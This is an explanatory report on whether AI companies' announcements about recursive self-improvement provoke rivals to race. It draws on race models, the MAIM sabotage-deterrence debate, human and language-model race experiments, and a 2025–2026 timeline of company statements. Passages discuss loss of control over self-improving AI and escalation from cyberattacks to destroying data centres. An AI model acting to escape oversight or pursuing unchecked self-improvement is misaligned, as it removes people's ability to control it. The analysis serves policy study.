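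When a company makes a conditional offer to slow down, rivals can read the conditions, but they would need some means of verification to know whether it had really slowed. They can infer little about the company's progress from the offer, because a leader might make it to protect a lead and a laggard might make it to gain time. The offer is better evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, provided that keeping the promise would require a sacrifice, which it wouldn't if nobody will ever meet the conditions. Rivals will still want to know whether the offer is real, because their own decision to stop may depend on it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

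Companies often mix these kinds of statements. Anthropic published its figures on code together with a warning about RSI, and a rival could act on the figures while ignoring the warning.

### When news of a lead makes a rival speed up or give up

A rival that learns it is behind has to judge how much extra effort would improve its chances. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a formula that is helpful here:

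P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m·d))

P is a competitor's chance of winning, and d is its lead in performance, which is negative if the competitor is behind. The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m = 0, the winner is random, and when m is very large, even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory.

Suppose m is 10 and a crash programme would raise a rival's performance by 0.1. If the two competitors are level, the programme raises the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. If the rival is 0.5 behind, its chance rises only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. A rival that would pay for the programme only if it added at least five percentage points would speed up in the first case and give up in the second. Economists would call the lead contestable only in the first case. If m is 1, the programme adds about 2.5 points in both cases, so news of a lead would hardly affect the rival's decision.

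Some firms announce progress in the hope that rivals will give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons economists have suggested for why a firm might disclose research it could have kept secret, including to show commitment to the race and to persuade risk-averse competitors to leave it. An announcement will persuade competitors to leave only if they believe they can't catch up.

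The Soviet Union tried something similar in 1957, when its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that its factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped that the United States would see itself as far behind and avoid an arms race. The US Air Force did believe that the country was behind, but the United States responded by building missiles faster. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a real achievement that everyone could see, also made the United States speed up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. In both cases, Americans thought they could still catch up.

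News can also speed up a race without revealing who is ahead, by convincing people that the goal is reachable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began concealing their work and the government greatly increased its spending. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of two states pursuing superintelligence. Confidence that superintelligence is possible makes racing more attractive, and racing is most attractive when the two states are nearly level.

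RSI could leave rivals only a short time to contest a lead. In the earlier example, a three-month gap widens tenfold once the leader automates its research. A rival that expects this has a strong reason to accelerate as soon as it hears that the leader is close, because it may be unable to catch up if it waits. It has a reason to give up only once the leader has pulled away. If copying stays easy, though, the rival may do neither and follow a few months behind.

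Hostility matters too, because a competitor that fears defeat will risk more for a small chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states racing to deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. An announcement that a company's managers would dismiss could therefore alarm a government that sees the announcer as an enemy.

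### When a rival tries to stop the leader

A state that can't catch up or accept defeat may try to stop the leader instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts since Thucydides have considered shifts in power a cause of war. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

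*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), contains the best-known argument that states would sabotage a bid for RSI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta. Their term for the closed loop is "intelligence recursion". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Recursion is the most plausible way for one state to gain AI far more capable than anyone else's.
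2. Other states could not trust the leader to use that AI peacefully, and they would also suffer if the leader lost control of it.
3. An AI project is easier to sabotage than to protect.
4. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expects this will not try.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The paper presents such a standoff as a possible default outcome.

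The second step is fairly convincing. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends the argument, notes that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The last step is much weaker. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence requires a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Satellites can photograph missile silos and launch sites, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments. The move from directed research to the closed loop may also be so gradual that no single act looks like a bid for dominance. MIRI's earlier paper is more hopeful and says that states could get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects.

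In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They expect the rules of engagement to be far less clear than in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. However, a lead of months could be enough to gain one if recursive self-improvement works as its believers expect.

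In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who has never heard of the threat, or thinks it is a bluff, will carry on and may provoke an attack. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier. But they acknowledge that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so this risk alone is not a reason to prefer racing.

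Announcing a goal with a target date is therefore riskier for a company than it looks. The date gives a hostile state a deadline for acting, and impressive progress figures could persuade it that the deadline is real. There is much stronger reason to think that states would want to stop a bid for RSI than that they would recognise one in time, so a state might attack because of an announcement rather than anything it had detected. Public statements could also help prevent an attack if governments said clearly in advance which projects they would sabotage, because other governments would then know what to avoid.

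### Whether it is safer to know a rival's progress

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* that openness can intensify a race, though people often assume it calms one by letting everyone see that nobody is about to win.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI works with a probability of 70 percent and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When μ is high, capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

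The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with the greatest enmity the model allows (e = 1):

| μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the big risks. A weak team wins only when the other is weak too, which is uncommon if μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) is high. If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader skimps on safety whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information".

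The curse depends on how hostile the teams are. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when both capabilities are public and 56 percent when they are private. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but companies that constantly test their own models can hardly remain ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be.

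Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, a team's chance of winning follows the formula given earlier, so luck plays a part unless m is very large. If both sides' capabilities are published, competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut back on safety.

In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. At that value, a competitor that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent by lowering its safety by 0.1. When m is lower, reducing safety gains too little to be worth the risk, and public information makes the race safer.

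This result matters for RSI because people who expect an intelligence explosion believe that a small lead could be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states tend to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. So publishing progress is most dangerous when a company has also persuaded its rivals that the first to reach RSI will win outright. Publishing the same figures would be less dangerous if rivals expected the lead to be temporary.

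Secrecy can also be dangerous. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. But secrecy can prevent a race. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not start their own programmes in response because they did not know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues use such cases to illustrate their model rather than to test it, and nobody has measured m for AI.

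### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

In both models, competitors either know each other's capabilities or they don't. A real company can choose what to publish, and its rivals can draw conclusions from that choice. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a company that has found a danger and must decide whether to disclose it publicly.

Laboratory A tests its model and sometimes finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. If it issues a public warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. The warning proves that the hazard is real but doesn't reveal how advanced A's research is. Laboratory B sees only whether A has issued a warning, and then either keeps to its schedule or brings forward its next research investment. Ding's numerical example assumes the following:

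- A finds a hazard in 20 percent of evaluations. It is advanced in 70 percent of those cases, but in only 10 percent of the others.
- Accelerating is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if A is not. It costs B 3, plus another 3 if a hazard is confirmed, because rushing is then more dangerous.
- If B accelerates, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not.
- Preparing a warning costs A anything from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely.

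After a warning, accelerating subtracts a total of 6 from B's payoff, so it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 60 percent chance that A is advanced.

A also gains privately from warning, through its own lower risk of an accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Suppose this private gain is 4. If B never accelerated, A would warn whenever the cost was below 4, whether or not it was advanced. Seventy percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would do better to accelerate. But if B always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would warn only when the cost was below 1, and a less advanced one only when it was below 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would do better not to accelerate.

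The stable outcome is between these extremes. B accelerates after 60.6 percent of warnings, which deters enough advanced laboratories that they issue exactly 60 percent of the warnings. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have a valuable lead to lose. If preparing the warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by 3, a less advanced laboratory will publish it, but an advanced one with the same evidence will not.

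In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on average as long as B accelerates after fewer than 75 percent of them. The last column of the table adds a confidential channel that B can't see.

| | Return of 4, public warnings only | Return of 7, public warnings only | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
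|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

Raising the return from 4 to 7 produces more warnings but makes them harmful on average, because B now accelerates every time. Smaller rewards can still help, since the safest return in this example is about 2.5, most of which would have to come from outside. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to lower its own accident risk, because the laboratory would not accept the cost and the competition unless the protection outweighed the extra danger. That guarantee no longer holds when outside rewards give the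 laboratory another reason to warn.

A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public one, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points rather than 3. A's return is then 3.75 rather than 4, which means an advanced laboratory gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially. If B accelerated after more than 8.3 percent of public warnings, an advanced laboratory would expect to lose more than 0.25 by going public (0.083 × 3 = 0.25). All advanced laboratories would then report confidentially, only less advanced ones would warn in public, and B would have no reason to accelerate. B therefore accelerates after only 8.3 percent of public warnings, even though about two-thirds of the advanced laboratories that report a hazard still do so publicly.

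An outside observer who read only the public warnings could easily miss these changes in the rival's behavior, because advanced laboratories issue 60 or 61 percent of the warnings in all three cases. Ding suggests that an oversight body should also receive confidential records of every evaluation, including those that companies choose not to publish.

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they are not a forecast. The model also assumes that B can catch up with A. If it could not, news of A's progress would discourage it. Real warnings also often come with test scores, from which rivals can learn about progress directly.

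### From verified hazards to plans for RSI

Ding's model covers verified warnings about hazards, so it applies to stated RSI plans only by analogy. A laboratory in the model can't issue a warning without evidence, but any company can announce that it will automate research by a certain date. Advanced laboratories might still keep quiet to protect their leads, while weaker ones might announce bold plans to attract money and staff. A rival would then have reason to discount a bold plan even more than a warning.

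In the model, most of the benefit of a warning comes from defenders who know how to act on it, but an RSI plan contains nothing for them to repair. If a warning lowered accident risk by only 1 point instead of 3, and outside rewards kept the laboratory's return at 4, the rival would still accelerate after 60.6 percent of warnings. Each warning would then raise the chance of an accident by about 1.4 points on average. A public warning about RSI is therefore more useful if it includes a specific request, such as for inspectors or better security, that governments can meet before the rival has caught up.

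The analogy also suggests that silence should not reassure anyone. If the companies closest to RSI have the most to lose from disclosing it, public statements could make the industry look further from RSI than it is. Governments would learn more from mandatory confidential reports from every frontier developer, since no company could then protect its lead by staying quiet.

### What happened when people played the race

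These models all assume that competitors calculate carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race to see how they would really behave.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each further round it had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the two shared if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything to a setback. If they had chosen Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, and it was proportionally lower if they had chosen it less often.

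A race lasted nine rounds on average. The payoffs in the game, as Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set them out, imply the following expected winnings for a nine-round race in which neither player changes course:

| Highest setback risk | Both always Safe | Only you Unsafe | Both always Unsafe | Only your opponent Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
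| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At the lowest risk, Unsafe gives a player a better result whatever the opponent does. At the two higher risks, a player choosing between Safe and Unsafe does better by matching the opponent, and both players are much better off if both stay Safe. News about the other player's behaviour is therefore valuable, and it can lead both to choose Safe or both to choose Unsafe.

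Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8 to 1.9.

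The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not reduce the odds of choosing it again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test the patterns.

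Players also saw each other's actual moves. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people respond to a rival they can see taking risks, but it does not show that they would respond to an announced plan. And each player's setback harmed only that player, whereas a loss of control could harm everyone.

### What happened when language models played it

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Choices also varied far more from person to person than they did from game to game for most of the models.

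Similar averages can hide quite different behaviour. The opponent's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

In races with three to five players, a few words in the prompt could easily change the result. With no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano, without special instructions, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position.

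It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected winnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not report results on these questions for the seven models they compared with people. A government or company using language models to simulate a rival's response to an announcement could get opposite answers by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt.

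## Checking the predictions against what has been announced

AI companies have made many public statements about RSI since October 2025, so it is possible to look at how real competitors responded. But these companies launch products often enough that some launches will follow a rival's announcement by chance. Suppose a company makes a notable move about once a month, at random. The chance of a move in the week after an announcement is about 21 percent, so seven announcements would be followed by one or two apparent reactions through coincidence alone. A move therefore counts as a reaction only if it came after the announcement, the company had not already planned it, and nothing else explains it equally well.

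### Goals, forecasts and warnings

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it described as "instrumental in creating itself". According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI had used the model to debug its training runs, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its evaluations. This work is useful, but it falls far short of a model building its successor alone.

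Rivals soon made similar claims. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, from March, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calling RSI, in its broadest sense, "a present phenomenon". In the same month, Elon Musk said of his company xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Google DeepMind had said in 2025 that one of its models had made its own training more efficient. All these claims can be true without a closed loop. The computer scientist John Thickstun told reporters that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next.

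In May, Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance at 60 percent or more in *Automating AI Research* that AI research with no human involvement will be possible by the end of 2028. Clark argues that AI can already do most of the engineering. On a test of reproducing published research, for example, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. Clark does not think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but doubts that it needs to, for the same reason Anthropic gives.

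Clark also counts the industry's stated goals, and the money behind them, as a reason to expect progress. The forecast is therefore based partly on other companies' announcements, and a rival that treated OpenAI's goals and Clark's forecast as independent evidence would count some of it twice.

After Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" "erupted on social media", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. On September 6 OpenAI declared its intern goal met and published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The essay reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that AI could keep progressing at its current speed into RSI. Pachocki also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards RSI because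 it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". A rival reading the essay would learn that OpenAI has encouraging results and means to continue, and that its chief scientist is worried.

Other large developers have been more reserved. Clark calls Google DeepMind the most circumspect of the three leading companies and quotes its position that automation of alignment research "should be done when feasible". *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by two Meta researchers (Weston and Foerster, 2025), calls self-improvement "fraught with danger" and argues for building AI that does research with people. It is a research paper, not a statement of Meta's plans.

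Clark's list of organisations that aim to automate AI research includes no Chinese developer. Chinese companies may care more about applications, as a professor in China told Field and colleagues, or they may see no advantage in announcing such plans. Clark does mention research that uses language models to write low-level code for Huawei's Ascend chips, which automates part of AI development without any talk of RSI.

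New companies have been the most open about their plans. By May, Recursive Superintelligence had raised $500 million to automate AI research, and another start-up, Mirendil, had announced a very similar aim. In July, Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that companies expecting a breakthrough were raising hundreds of millions. In August, four leading figures in computing left Google to automate the scientific method, according to *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026).

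### What rivals did next

The table pairs each main signal with a later move by a competitor. It omits Clark's forecast because no particular move by a competitor seems to have followed from it.

| Signal | Later move by others | Under way before the signal? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: OpenAI sets its two goals | By May 2026, start-ups raise money to automate AI research | Unclear | Better coding agents; plentiful investment |
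| February 5: OpenAI says a model helped create itself | March: an Anthropic researcher and Musk make similar claims | Yes, the work they described was | Reporters were asking about RSI |
| April 7: Anthropic's warning about Mythos | April 14: OpenAI widens access to its cybersecurity tools | Partly, since the programme began in February | A planned expansion; demand from defenders |
| June 4: Anthropic's figures and warning | September 6: OpenAI publishes its own figures | Partly, since the intern goal was due in September | The deadline; the July break-in |
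| By September 1: a rumour about mathematics | September 1: OpenAI starts work on the same problems | Partly, since a stronger model was in training | The model's new abilities |
| September 6: OpenAI's figures and Pachocki's essay | Mid-September: Anthropic publishes new figures | Probably, since it had published figures in June | Regular reporting |

OpenAI's goals did not prompt its main competitors to start automating research. Anthropic had introduced a threshold for AI research a year earlier, in October 2024, and had released Claude Code in February 2025. The goals may have made it easier for start-ups to raise money, but investors could see for themselves how fast coding agents were improving.

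Companies do seem to match one another's disclosures. OpenAI published its figures three months after Anthropic did, and Anthropic published its next set less than two weeks later. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "encourage a norm of public disclosure", and Anthropic urged competitors to publish similar measures. Even if each company was responding to the other, it was responding by publishing, which does not require anyone to do research faster.

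AI companies probably respond more to rivals' products than to their statements. Transformer notes that in early 2026 Wired interviewed more than 30 OpenAI employees about the company's race to catch up with Claude Code. OpenAI's employees could try Claude Code themselves but couldn't check what Anthropic said about its internal research. Meta reacted differently to being behind. It delayed a model after disappointing internal tests, and its executives reportedly discussed temporarily leasing Google's Gemini, an alternative to both speeding up and giving up.

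The visible reaction after Pachocki's essay was cautious. A week later, several AI industry leaders joined a public call to slow down, though ABC News connects that call with wider fears about AI escaping human control. The call is also not evidence of what anyone did with their chips.

METR provided a more credible signal in November, when it estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. The estimate came from outside the company, so rivals have less reason to dismiss it as advertising. Mowshowitz writes that the report moved many people towards expecting RSI sooner. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. A competitor that changed its plans because of METR's estimate would barely have had time to show it.

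### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The best-documented case of a company reacting to news of a rival concerns mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the following sequence:

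- August 28: OpenAI began training an internal model that performed far better than its predecessors, including at mathematics.
- September 1: OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones, and on some easier problems.
- September 5: The agents found a proof that the equations can break down, about 88 hours after the first of them had started. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours.
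- September 8: OpenAI announced the result.

The rumour came first, and OpenAI gives the rumour and the jump in the model's performance as its two reasons for the effort. This is strong evidence that the rumour influenced OpenAI, because a company gains little by admitting that gossip about a competitor set its priorities. But OpenAI would probably have tried such a strong model on famous problems before long, so the rumour more likely affected when OpenAI started and how hard it tried than whether it tried.

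The rumour was also wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. The exaggerated report caused a real acceleration, much as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles did, because it suggested, correctly, that such problems were now within reach.

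Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one, and OpenAI denied the allegations, as Scientific American reports. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models, though it considers this unlikely. What reached OpenAI matters for the theory because a leaked method gives a rival part of the solution, whereas news that a problem is solvable only helps it choose what to work on. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of trust, since researchers may stop using AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

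The effort also used little computing power by OpenAI's standards. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. If the company's hardware can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, that is 3 percent of one day's output, although a stronger model would need more computing power for each token. A computer could check the answer, and a failed attempt would have harmed nobody. A crash programme to achieve RSI would be far more expensive, its success would be harder to recognise, and failure could be dangerous. A company willing to start an effort like OpenAI's on a rumour might therefore wait for better evidence before starting a crash programme.

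However, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was not prioritising making its models better at mathematical research, because RSI and automated alignment research were more urgent. If a rumour can lead the company to redirect thousands of agents to a subject it ranks lower, a rumour about RSI might provoke a larger response. But a company that already directs its research towards RSI has less left to redirect.

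### The Mythos warning

Anthropic disclosed on April 7, 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. A week later OpenAI widened its "trusted access" programme, which gives approved users its models for cybersecurity work. In a podcast interview released on April 21, Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

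OpenAI may have expanded its programme in reaction to Anthropic's announcement, since the expansion came afterwards and a week is long enough to bring a launch forward. But the programme had been running since February 5, and OpenAI may have scheduled the expansion long before April. It may also have had a new model ready, or requests from organisations that wanted to join. Ding, who recounts both this case and the Navier–Stokes one, concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's timetable.

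Even proof of a connection would give little support to the theory that warnings speed up research, because giving defenders wider access is different from bringing forward a training run and could make everyone safer. Anthropic also published test scores with its warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer the model's ability from the decision to warn. Ding's model is about that inference, and in the Mythos episode its effect cannot be separated from the effect of the scores.

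### Warning, marketing, recruitment or lobbying?

People who think the statements are honest can point to the speakers' reluctance and to what the companies have done. Clark says he came to the 2028 forecast "reluctantly", and on the BBC he defended Anthropic's June report by saying that people want the option to "put your foot on the brake". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, thinks RSI may be "the worst idea in the history of humanity", but he believes the companies when they say they are getting closer to it.

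OpenAI also restricted its most advanced models in August, which is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But it gave up less than it seemed to, because it used about 85 percent of the freed computing power for extra work on other models.

Others see the announcements as marketing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI", replacing the older slogan of artificial general intelligence. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the intern goal, defined it, measured the result and announced it itself. Anthropic's June report came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Genetic Literacy Project's *What’s behind Anthropic’s warning about the accelerating development of AI* gives the valuation as $965 billion. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because a warning that a company's product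 might escape human control could also put investors off.

Recruitment is a likely motive for the start-ups, which need money and staff before they have anything to sell. *Beyond Superintelligence* describes them as organising capital and talent around the single bet that a closed loop is the fastest route to superintelligence, and warns that marketing now surrounds the word "recursive". For established companies, recruitment is harder to separate from the other motives, since an ambitious goal attracts researchers whether or not the people who set it believe in it.

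Some critics think the warnings are a way to shape regulation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports sceptics' view that such statements draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said: "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." OpenAI openly supports regulation, saying that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards RSI publicly, and Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards. Such rules might benefit a leading company that already meets them, though they would also restrict what that company could do.

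These readings can all be partly right. Perrigo (2026) points out in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that companies warn about self-improving AI while working to create it. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on AI's effects on society, has admitted that it can feel as if the company is "speaking out of both sides of our mouths". The best test of a company's motive is whether it accepts something that a company seeking only publicity would avoid, such as a delayed product or an outside audit it cannot control.

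A warning's effect on a race depends more on how a rival interprets it than on the speaker's real motive. In Ding's numerical example, a rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that the other laboratory is advanced, and half of the downside of speeding up comes from the confirmed danger. A rival that believed in the progress but dismissed the danger as marketing would leave out that half and speed up at a 30 percent chance. If it thought the progress was exaggerated too, it might ignore the warning altogether. Altman's remark is compatible with either view.

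### Evidence that would show a speed-up

The most direct evidence would be a competitor's plans from before and after an announcement. Ding recommends comparing the date of a company's move with its existing schedules for computing power and product launches, and distinguishing faster research from wider access for defenders. Companies would have to file those schedules with an auditor or regulator in advance, because they could easily adjust plans reconstructed afterwards to suit themselves. If a company had scheduled a training run for June and moved it to April within days of a rival's announcement, that would be good evidence of rival acceleration, and internal messages giving the announcement as the reason would strengthen it.

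One early move would not show that announcements speed up the race in general. To show that, researchers would need to compare what happened after many announcements, including those after which nothing happened, with ordinary periods. They would also need to look for companies that slowed down or gave up, since news of a lead can have that effect. They would need to analyze announcements that came with a new product separately, because a rival could be reacting to the product.

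Ding's model predicts that a rival would always speed up if an auditor published every dangerous finding, but would do so only about 61 percent of the time in the main example if laboratories chose what to publish. Researchers could test this if a government made publication compulsory for reasons unrelated to the state of AI research, provided that companies did not respond by running fewer tests.

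Outsiders can do something similar with job advertisements. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed open positions at the leading AI companies and found a fast increase in sales and marketing roles. Outsiders could count the advertisements for work on automated research each week and see whether the number rises after a competitor's announcement. One weakness of this measure is that a company that succeeds in automating research may advertise for fewer researchers. Purchases of computing power would be more informative, but companies often sign those contracts long before the chips arrive, so the contract date matters more than the delivery date.

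## Judging whether rivals would slow down together

An announcement can make rivals speed up, but some of them say they would rather slow down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, starts from this exchange and explains why rivals who all want to slow down might fail to do so.

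### When a firm would rather stop

In the model, two firms improve their AI at full speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still improving its AI, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. This risk ends once both have stopped.

A firm that continues AI development for another month raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all in a disaster. It therefore keeps going while the percentage gain exceeds that risk. Once the risk is greater, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops.

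Suppose two rival firms are level, and either can raise its profits at a rate of 40 percent a year by advancing alone. Half the gain comes from a more valuable product and half from customers taken from the rival. The disaster rate starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every year, so it reaches 40 percent a year after three years. If each firm can see at once what the other is doing, both stop by then, because whoever stops first knows that the other will no longer gain by continuing. The chance that disaster has already struck by then is about 40 percent.

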